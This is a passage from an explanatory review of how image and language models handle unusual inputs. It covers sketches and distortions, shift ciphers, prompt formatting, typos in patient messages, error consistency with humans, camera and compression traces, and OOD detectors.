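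However, the distortions were hard for people too. The best models did about as well as the best of 19 people on three of the distortions, and much better on the other three. This is evidence of real flexibility, and it counts against explaining every success by the training data. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because Li and colleagues tested 58 of them and used the best one for each condition. Also, although the distortions were new, the objects were familiar, because the underlying photographs came from ImageNet and many of the models had trained on ImageNet.

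### What success on a strange picture tells a user

Suppose a museum finds that a model correctly names the objects in its old sketches. The model may have learned from millions of sketches, or it may be good at applying what it knows to unfamiliar styles. We would expect success either way, so it is hardly evidence for one explanation over the other. Which explanation is right doesn't matter if the museum only has sketches. But if it also gives the model rubbings of carved stone, which may be rare in the training data, experience with sketches may not be enough.

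Having similar pictures in the training data also doesn't guarantee success. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some styles and tested them on others. The similarity of a test picture to its closest match in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely CLIP had matched the picture to its correct label before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better. This is not very surprising, because CLIP uses the same match to classify pictures, but it suggests that fine-tuning mostly preserved what CLIP could already do.

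Newer models may answer a question about a sketch correctly without relying on the sketch. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, in what order someone had drawn the parts of an object. The models tended to give the usual human order for objects that most people draw in the same way. The researchers blanked, withheld or swapped the sketches, and traced this knowledge to the models' language component. The models had learned how people usually draw a coffee cup, for example, and did not need to work out the order from the picture.

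In the LAION experiments, researchers could separate coverage from flexibility by counting the renditions in the training data, removing them and training again. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of overlap with the tests, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Outsiders cannot run the same experiments on CLIP or any other model whose training data are secret.

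Outsiders can still look for indirect signs. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions and found that existing methods of detecting this failed or gave inconsistent results. Their method changes the meaning of a test item in a controlled way and checks whether the model can still answer. It can expose a model that has memorised the test, but a model that has seen millions of other sketches would probably pass. An outsider could also invent a new style, as Li and colleagues did with their distortions, but would have to guess that the developer's data contain nothing like it.

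## Does the same mismatch occur in text?

Two kinds of text can look equally strange to a reader even though one is common on the internet and the other is rare. Language models learn mostly from internet text, so this difference may affect how well they handle each kind. Shift ciphers are a good test case. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and counting back three places decodes it.

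There are 25 possible shifts, and people use some far more than others. Members of online forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. Writers who explain ciphers tend to use a shift of 3, as Julius Caesar did, or a shift of 1, the simplest example. Someone who can decode one shift can decode any of them, and an encoded sentence looks like gibberish whichever shift produced it.

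### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on every shift. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site, told the models which shift they had used, and included an example. The table gives the share of sentences each model decoded correctly.

| Shift | Typical use | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Simplest example | 0% | 82% |
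| **2** | Rare | 0% | 2% |
| **3** | Caesar's cipher | 0% | 76% |
| **13** | Hiding spoilers | 21% | 51% |
| **Each of the other 21** | Rare | 0% | Below 3% |

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were also the three most common in C4, a public collection of web text. A shift of 13 was over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. Difficulty can't explain the results, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3. The models also scored above 99% on a spelling test of 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but the decoding method is the same for every shift.

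GPT-4's performance does not match frequency exactly. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4.

A comparison of sorting tasks supports the idea that a task's frequency affects accuracy. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in the web corpus C4. For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% respectively.

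Accuracy also depended on how ordinary the decoded sentence was. McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, so that a sentence about building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle. They then shuffled the words to make a third set. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

Bayes' rule suggests why. The probability of an answer, given the code, is proportional to

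p(code|answer) × p(answer)

Only one answer fits the code, so p(answer), which measures how common the answer is as text, should matter only if the model decodes imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model rates the fit of the correct word "jungle" at 0.8 and of "bridge" at 0.1. If "bridge" is 20 times as likely as "jungle" in that sentence, multiplying fit by likelihood gives "bridge" 2.0 and "jungle" 0.8, so the model chooses "bridge". McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models literally do this calculation.

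The mistakes can therefore be hard to spot. One sentence, encoded with a shift of 12, said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That is fluent English, so a user who couldn't decode the message would see no sign of an error.

### Ciphers and newer models

Models had to answer straight away in the 2023 tests, and McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better if they worked in steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy studied step-by-step decoding of single words in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which summarises their results, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B still did better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 than with other shifts.

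*Strategy-Induct* presents a way to generate instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. These instructions helped more with the rarer shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when counting back goes past A. So part of the difficulty with rare shifts was probably in carrying out the steps. The benefit was uneven, though. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

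OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested o1 on shift ciphers. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less likely. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also produced far more reasoning text for the rarer shift, 12, even where its accuracy was nearly the same for both. The rarer shift was evidently still harder for o1, but the extra reasoning made up for the difficulty on ordinary sentences.

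Current models can solve much harder ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers by general-purpose models. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and needed to learn very little about codebreaking. The model took six hours to decode the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

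Nobody had published solutions to these ciphers, so the models could not have memorised them. Their successes show that GPT-4's failure to count back two places is no guide to what models can do now. But the successes don't show whether rarity still matters, because nobody compared common and rare ciphers of equal difficulty. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help the AI. That could mean either that the training text contains few similar examples or that too little material survives from the same writer or period.

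### The format of a question

Readers hardly notice whether a question labels its options "(A)" or "[A]", or whether a space or a line break separates its parts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much such details affect a model's accuracy. On 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a list of answers, they varied the capitals, punctuation, spacing and numbering but kept the wording and examples the same.

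For each task, they compared the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats. Across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, though the search covered 320 formats. The gaps remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. These figures compare the best and worst formats, so a user who picks a format at random would usually lose less than they suggest.

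The choice of format could even change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, which suggests that a format's frequency online is not the main reason a model does well with it. If it were, the same formats should suit most models, since their training texts presumably overlap a great deal. Sclar and colleagues did not count how often each format occurs in training text, so they could not test this directly.

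Some newer models are much less sensitive to how people phrase their instructions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku asked every question with three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a detailed method to follow, and an order to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

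Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, but two small models that scored between 57% and 63% also varied by less than 2 points. On a separate test of only 77 questions, one of them ranged from 53% to 70%, so some apparent sensitivity to wording may be chance. Ku also found that shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference. The study did not vary spacing or punctuation, so it doesn't show that the effects Sclar and colleagues measured have disappeared.

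The format of the answer can matter too. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to reply in formats that programs can read, such as JSON. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reasoned and wrote substantially worse. Most of the loss came from the request for a format, and most of it disappeared when a model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing.

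### Spacing, typing errors and tone in patient messages

A doctor may not notice an extra space in a patient's message and would normally ignore a typing error. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether language models do the same. They took cancer patients' questions and posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and excluded cases where the patient's sex mattered medically. They then changed the messages in nine ways, such as adding spaces or typing errors, removing signs of gender, and making the tone more dramatic or less certain.

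Four models answered each version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers also reran the original text and subtracted the variation between those answers.

In a second experiment, the same models had to diagnose 1,333 written cases, mostly from medical exams. The last column of the table comes from a version in which the model questioned a simulated patient over several turns. All figures are changes in percentage points.

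| Change to the text | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home | Accuracy of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dramatic or colloquial tone** | +12.9 | +5.9 | Not tested |
| **Uncertain tone** | +9.8 | +2.3 | Not tested |
| **Typing errors** | +7.0 | +1.8 | −6.5 |
| **Extra spaces** | +6.4 | +3.1 | −9.1 |
| **All capitals** | +5.4 | +2.9 | −8.0 |

Overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, because other answers improved. Accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that the models wrongly told more patients to stay at home. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but that figure is the share of advice that changed in either direction. Advice to manage at home increased by about 5 percentage points.

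The results for spaces, typing errors and capitals are easier to interpret than those for tone. The researchers made these changes with simple rules, so the medical content stayed the same. They used Llama 3 8B to change the tone, and a patient who sounds less sure about a symptom has arguably given the doctor different information. The same small model also classified all the answers, though the researchers checked samples of its classifications by hand.

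A newer study includes the comparison with doctors that the first one lacked. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models answer the same three questions about care. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. This time the researchers changed only gender and tone, so the study does not compare physicians and models on typing errors or spacing.

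On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the cases were rewritten in a dramatic or colloquial tone. To reduce the risk that a rewrite had changed the medical facts, the researchers also separately analyzed the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

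| | Average change in accuracy on these cases |
|---|---|
| **Physicians** | +0.8 points |
| **MedGemma 27B** | −1.3 points |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −3.5 points |
| **GPT-4o** | −3.6 points |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | −13.0 points |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | −14.2 points |

The physicians appear stable partly because the researchers chose the cases based on whether physicians changed their advice. The large losses of the last two models are still hard to dismiss. MedGemma lost the least but had the lowest accuracy on the original messages, so a stable model is not necessarily accurate.

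The errors also differed in direction between the two studies. In the 2025 study, altered messages led models to recommend too little care. In the 2026 study, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages tended to make this more frequent. A hospital therefore could not correct for the effect by making the model more cautious. Neither this study nor Ku's tested any model released in 2026, so their figures may not apply to the latest ones.

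### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

Some grammatical patterns are more common in one subject area than another, and a model can use them as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the questions "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb as the first. A model they tested answered "France" to both.

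To study this under controlled conditions, they further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples linking pairs such as a city and its country, or a book and its author. Each kind of relation had its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the sentences in several ways and measured how often the largest model (13B) gave the expected answer.

| Change to the sentence | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
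|---|---|---|
| **None** | 94% | 40% |
| **Synonyms** | 93% | 42% |
| **Words with the opposite meaning** | 93% | 56% |
| **Random words, same grammar** | 13% | 24% |
| **Paraphrase with different grammar** | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but using a pattern from another subject cut accuracy by more than half. If the model had only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the pattern should not have mattered. However, the model seldom gave the expected answer to nonsense, so the Paris example shows a possible result but not a typical one.

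Shaib and colleagues also deliberately used vague wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, which gives little indication of whether the answer should be a country or a language. The pattern was therefore often the best clue available. The experiment shows that models can learn such shortcuts, but not how often they rely on them when the question is clear.

The researchers tested existing models on questions from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. One task was to label the sentiment of short messages. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with patterns that counted as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

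Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Another problem is that they counted a pattern as familiar for a question if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. Replacing a few words with synonyms would probably leave many of those answers unchanged, so some gap between the two groups was likely whatever the cause. They did not test reasoning models, which might depend less on such patterns.

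### Is the unusual text really rare in training?

Researchers can count sentence patterns or ciphers in a model's training text only if they have that text. For most commercial models they don't, so they use public collections such as C4 instead. This is good enough for very large differences: if rot-13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in C4, it is probably also much more common in GPT-4's training text. Smaller differences are less certain to hold there, as GPT-4's better results with shifts of 1 and 3 suggest.

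Dates can show that a text is new to a model, but a new text is not OOD if similar texts are common in the training data. Ku used one LSAT from April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ended, so none of them could have seen its questions. The LSAT has existed since 1948, though, and the models had probably seen many similar questions.

None of the studies of formatting or patient messages measured how rare their changes were. Typing errors and odd spacing must be common on the internet as a whole. Gourabathina told MIT News that the medical datasets used for training are usually clean and structured, so these errors may be rare in medical text. A misspelled message to a doctor could therefore combine spelling errors and medical content, which are each familiar to the model but seldom occur together in training. Models may instead have seen many such messages and learned to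 associate the style with a certain kind of patient or reply. In that case the message would be in-distribution, and the change in advice would come from a shortcut.

As with sketches, an outsider can't tell whether a current model's success on a rare cipher comes from a general method or from practice, even with a complete copy of the public internet. Developers can generate practice problems for training that never appear online, including any number of messages with a shift of 12.

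## Do newer image models fail on the same images as people?

If an image model failed on the same images as people, users could tell which inputs were risky by looking at them. Equal accuracy does not guarantee that their errors match, because a person and a model may each get 80 of 100 images right but miss a different 20.

### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which they agree by chance is

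expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the share on which they actually agree:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. The table shows four ways their errors could overlap on 100 images.

| Both right | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the model right | Agreement | κ |
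|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 72 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 68% | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60% | −0.25 |

In the last row, the person and the model never fail on the same image, but they still agree on 60 images because both are usually right.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets a κ of 0.5 as the value expected if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on half of the images and worked independently on the rest.

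That reading holds only if the model and the person are equally accurate. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 images right and a person gets 60. Even if the person also fails on all five images the model gets wrong, κ is only 0.15. If the model makes no errors, κ is 0 no matter how the person does. κ can therefore be low just because the model is much better or much worse than people. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy.

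Two observers with the same strategy should make similar errors, but different strategies can also lead to similar errors. A high κ therefore does not prove that two observers share a strategy.

### More accurate models, different errors

In 2020, standard CNNs made very different errors from people. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 of them with human observers on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On all three, the CNNs agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. Agreement between CNNs and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the shape-texture pictures.

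A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models, including some trained on hundreds of millions of images. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

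The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets. Their errors were still different, and the most accurate model was one of the least human-like:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy Student, a large CNN** | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| **CLIP** | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| **BiT-M, a ResNet-101** | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
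| **ResNet-50** | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |

CLIP had the highest κ of all 52 models. The amount of training data can't fully explain this, since Noisy Student had almost as much. Better labels don't seem to explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels for ImageNet was no more robust or human-like than a standard one. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on the altered images, so CLIP's success appears to depend on combining its training method with a transformer.

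Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 image sets, and on these sets greater accuracy did not make their errors more human-like. People were more accurate on the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict pictures and blurred photographs), where a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ.

Part of this contrast may arise because the highest κ a model can reach depends on how close its accuracy is to people's. Improving a model's accuracy raises that limit when people are more accurate, but lowers it when the model is already ahead. Klein and colleagues point out that many of these comparisons involved very different accuracies, so κ had to be low whichever images the model failed on.

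There is also evidence that models resemble each other because they learn from the same pictures. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between two different CNNs trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on the repainted version that discourages reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. The pattern was much weaker on silhouettes, where the two values were 0.71 and 0.67.

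The rankings of individual models are less reliable than the overall gap between people and models. Most of the experiments had only four to ten participants, and κ depends on a small number of errors. Klein and colleagues simulated two equally accurate observers and found that, even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. When they recalculated the study's results from many random resamples of its data, that gap remained, but many of the differences between models could have been due to chance.

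### Measuring difficulty by human accuracy

An average over all altered images combines slight blur with blur so strong that nobody can recognise the object. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the conditions, each of which is one kind of distortion at one strength, by how difficult people found them. They reused the human results from 14 of the 17 sets from 2021. These 14 sets contain 65 conditions, most with results from four people.

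Their OOD score measures how far people's accuracy in a condition falls below their accuracy on undistorted images. An accuracy a is first converted to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score is an effect size known as Glass's Δ:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. On those images, the mean logit was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. If everyone scored 70% in some condition, the mean logit would be 0.85 and the score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.6. At 50% accuracy, the score would be −7.6. Because s always comes from the undistorted images, all conditions share one scale, and a condition in which people differ a lot does not get a milder score for that reason.

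People's accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in all but seven of the 65 conditions. A statistical model that looks for clusters in the scores divided the conditions into four levels:

- **Reference:** people do about as well as on undistorted images.
- **Near-OOD:** accuracy falls moderately, and people tend to fail on the same images.
- **Far-OOD:** accuracy falls further, and people's errors have less in common.
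- **Extreme-OOD:** people do no better than guessing.

The score makes it possible to compare distortions that look quite different. For example, certain strengths of blur were about as hard as certain strengths of a filter that keeps only fine detail. Difficulty was also more useful than the kind of distortion for predicting which categories people confused.

Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models with people, leaving out the extreme level because people showed no agreement with each other there to compare the models with. Besides error consistency, they used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label for images they both got wrong, corrected for chance. For example, a person and a model agree if both mistake a blurred cat for a dog. The two measures can differ. In some low-contrast conditions, people mostly failed on the same images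 but gave different wrong answers.

Each model's ratio is its average on the two measures divided by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

| Level | Closest to people | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-OOD** | Vision-language models and CNNs | Transformers trained without text |
| **Far-OOD** | Vision-language models and transformers trained without text | CNNs |

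(The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and transformers, but its results and abstract give the order shown here.)

Vision-language models were the only group near the top at both levels. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP came closest to people when researchers removed texture, shape or colour from photographs. Still, none of the models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, so one person's mistake on a distorted image is a better guide to how another person will respond than to how any of the models will.

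The reversal between CNNs and transformers is harder to interpret, because differences in accuracy limit κ here too. The transformers were often more accurate than the other models on mildly distorted images, and this alone could have lowered their κ. CNNs did very badly on some of the hardest images, which pushes κ towards zero. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this, since people have similar accuracies to one another. But in the far-OOD conditions CNNs also rarely chose the same wrong labels as people, which the limit on κ does not explain.

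The comparison also doesn't show that language makes a model see more like a person, because the vision-language models were trained on far larger and more varied collections than most of the other models, which were trained only on ImageNet. Those collections contain many blurred, noisy and low-contrast pictures, so conditions that are unusual for an ImageNet model may be fairly ordinary for CLIP. The study didn't include any recent general-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

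### Traces of the camera and of compression

The kind of model that agreed best with people on distorted images was also the most sensitive to differences that people barely see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 image encoders, the parts of models that turn a picture into an embedding. Some were trained with ImageNet labels, some on images alone, and others, such as CLIP, on images paired with text.

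They first checked whether embeddings reveal how a picture was processed after it was taken. They saved ImageNet pictures with six JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. With some vision-language encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It could also identify how much a picture had been sharpened or resized. Encoders trained on images alone generally revealed the least.

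To look for traces of the camera, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with records of the camera and its settings. People may photograph different things with different cameras, so the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture to hide most of the subject. Classifiers using each of the vision-language encoders still identified the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

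### Photographing the same object with two cameras

An encoder can represent which camera took a photograph without that information affecting the model's answer. To test whether it does affect the answer, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. They took both photographs from the same angle, without flash and with automatic settings.

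They then gave each encoder one photograph and had it find the other photograph of the same object in a collection by picking the image with the most similar embedding. The correct match always came from the other type of camera. In one version of the test, all the wrong images also came from that other type. In the second version, the wrong images came from the same type of camera as the first photograph.

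Every encoder did worse in the second version, and the vision-language encoders declined the most. One encoder that was almost perfect in the first version found the right photograph less than 85% of the time in the second. So for some photographs, a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera was a closer match than one of the same object taken with a different type.

Some of the differences between these cameras may be visible, since a compact camera from 2004 can produce noticeably different colours and sharpness from a recent phone. The researchers did not test whether people could tell the photographs apart, but a person would be very unlikely to mistake one object for another because of the camera.

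### When compression changes the predicted object

JPEG settings allow a stricter test, because researchers can change them without taking a new photograph. Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. They varied which training pictures shared the test picture's JPEG setting.

This can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.70 to a training picture of another dog and 0.66 to one of a wolf, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.05.

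| Training pictures with the test picture's setting | Similarity to the dog | Similarity to the wolf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 0.75 | 0.71 | Dog |
| **Neither** | 0.70 | 0.66 | Dog |
| **Only the dog** | 0.75 | 0.66 | Dog |
| **Only the wolf** | 0.70 | 0.71 | Wolf |

In the experiment, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline when all the training pictures had a different setting from the test picture, or when the settings were random. It fell substantially for many encoders when every class except the correct one shared the test picture's setting. When only the correct class shared that setting, the trace improved accuracy.

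Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were again the most affected, along with some CNNs trained on labels. Encoders trained on images alone were the least affected.

Ramos and colleagues call the two lopsided arrangements extreme because they require a different training set for each test picture. A milder form can easily arise in practice. If a hospital's images of healthy patients come from one scanner and most images of a disease come from another, a healthy patient scanned on the second scanner corresponds to the dog in the last row.

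A likely cause is that developers of vision-language models seldom alter the pictures during training. Encoders that learn from images alone usually see heavily recoloured and blurred versions of each picture, so they learn to ignore such changes. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP model with similar alterations, its embeddings contained much less information about processing, and processing affected the predicted object much less. Traces of the camera also became weaker, but less consistently. This can't be the whole explanation, because the embeddings of SigLIP, another vision-language model, contain less information about JPEG settings than CLIP's, although its developers didn't use heavy alterations either.

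### Why both results can be true

Xu and Ramos measured different things. Error consistency depends on which images a model gets wrong, and the main obstacle in Xu's images was visible distortion. If heavy blur hides a cat's ears, both a person and a model may fail, and κ rises. We can't infer much from this about how the model would handle a clear picture saved with a different JPEG setting.

Testing error consistency on clear pictures would not reveal much either, because people and good models get nearly all of them right, which leaves few errors to compare. The traces also did little harm in Ramos's experiments unless they were paired with the wrong labels, so a model could be sensitive to them and still pass an ordinary test, like the model that relied on the hospital marker.

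Ramos compared pictures with other pictures, as a search engine or a classifier based on stored examples would. CLIP usually compares a picture with written descriptions, which have no camera or JPEG setting for the picture to match. The traces might therefore do less damage in that case, though they could still shift the picture's embedding towards the wrong description.

### Training on people's judgements of similarity

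Researchers can train models to be more like people. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. A dog and a fish look different, but most people would group them together if the third picture were a chair. Models are good at telling similar classes apart but worse at such broad groupings. In one standard model, for example, the representations of lizards were close to those of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

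The method, called AligNet, has three steps:

1. Adjust the embeddings of a large vision-language model so that its choices match those of people, using 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. This model becomes the teacher.
2. Have the teacher judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, which would be far too many for people.
3. Fine-tune other models until the similarities between their embeddings match the teacher's, with a penalty for straying too far from their original weights.

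The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would score 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is about 67%. On new sets of pictures from broadly different categories, the other models' agreement with the majority choice rose from 35–57% before fine-tuning to 66–69% after. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, scored 61%.

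Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether this made the models more robust by training a simple classifier on each model's embeddings. On ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and up to 9.5. Gains were smaller on damaged photographs (1.8 points) and renditions (1.4 points), and SigLIP became slightly worse on both. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on similar tests was negligible or even harmful. The method seems to help most where the original model was weak.

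Accuracy also rose for every model on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the subtypes change between training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. But BREEDS and AligNet's sets of three pictures are both built from ImageNet, so the fine-tuning could already have taught the models that poodles belong with other dogs. A network trained from random weights on AligNet's judgements alone did almost as well on BREEDS as the pretrained models but much worse on the other robustness tests, which supports this suspicion.

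There is little reason to expect this training to remove the traces that Ramos and colleagues found. The original judgements used one picture per object, so nobody compared photographs of the same object from two cameras. Learning which objects belong together might indirectly weaken the camera's influence on a model. But the fine-tuned models are trained to copy the similarities of a teacher model, which is also a vision-language model, and they could inherit some of its sensitivity to traces. Testing them on the paired photographs would be a good way to find out.

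## Can software and testing reveal the shifts that people miss?

A change of scanner or file compression can alter a model's answers even when people notice no difference in the images, so developers use software to look for such changes. An OOD detector flags an input for a person to check when the input's score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often choose a threshold that lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, then count how many OOD inputs also pass. They also report the AUC, with OOD inputs as the positive cases.

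### How a detector scores one input

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. A classifier computes a number z for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(label k) = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

The detector flags the input if the largest probability is low. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 98%, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 51%.

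Other detectors use the model's internal features, usually the list of numbers e that the network computes just before its answer. The developer records the average features μ of the training images in each class, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance = smallest value, over all classes, of (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

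The matrix makes a deviation count for less if the feature normally varies a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first feature adds 25 to the distance, but the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25. The detector that caught Borji's heavily altered pictures worked this way.

A third option, which Nguyen and colleagues had suggested, is to estimate p(x) and flag inputs with low density. Generative models, which learn to produce new images like those they were trained on, later made it possible to test the idea.

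### Why house numbers seemed more typical than the training data

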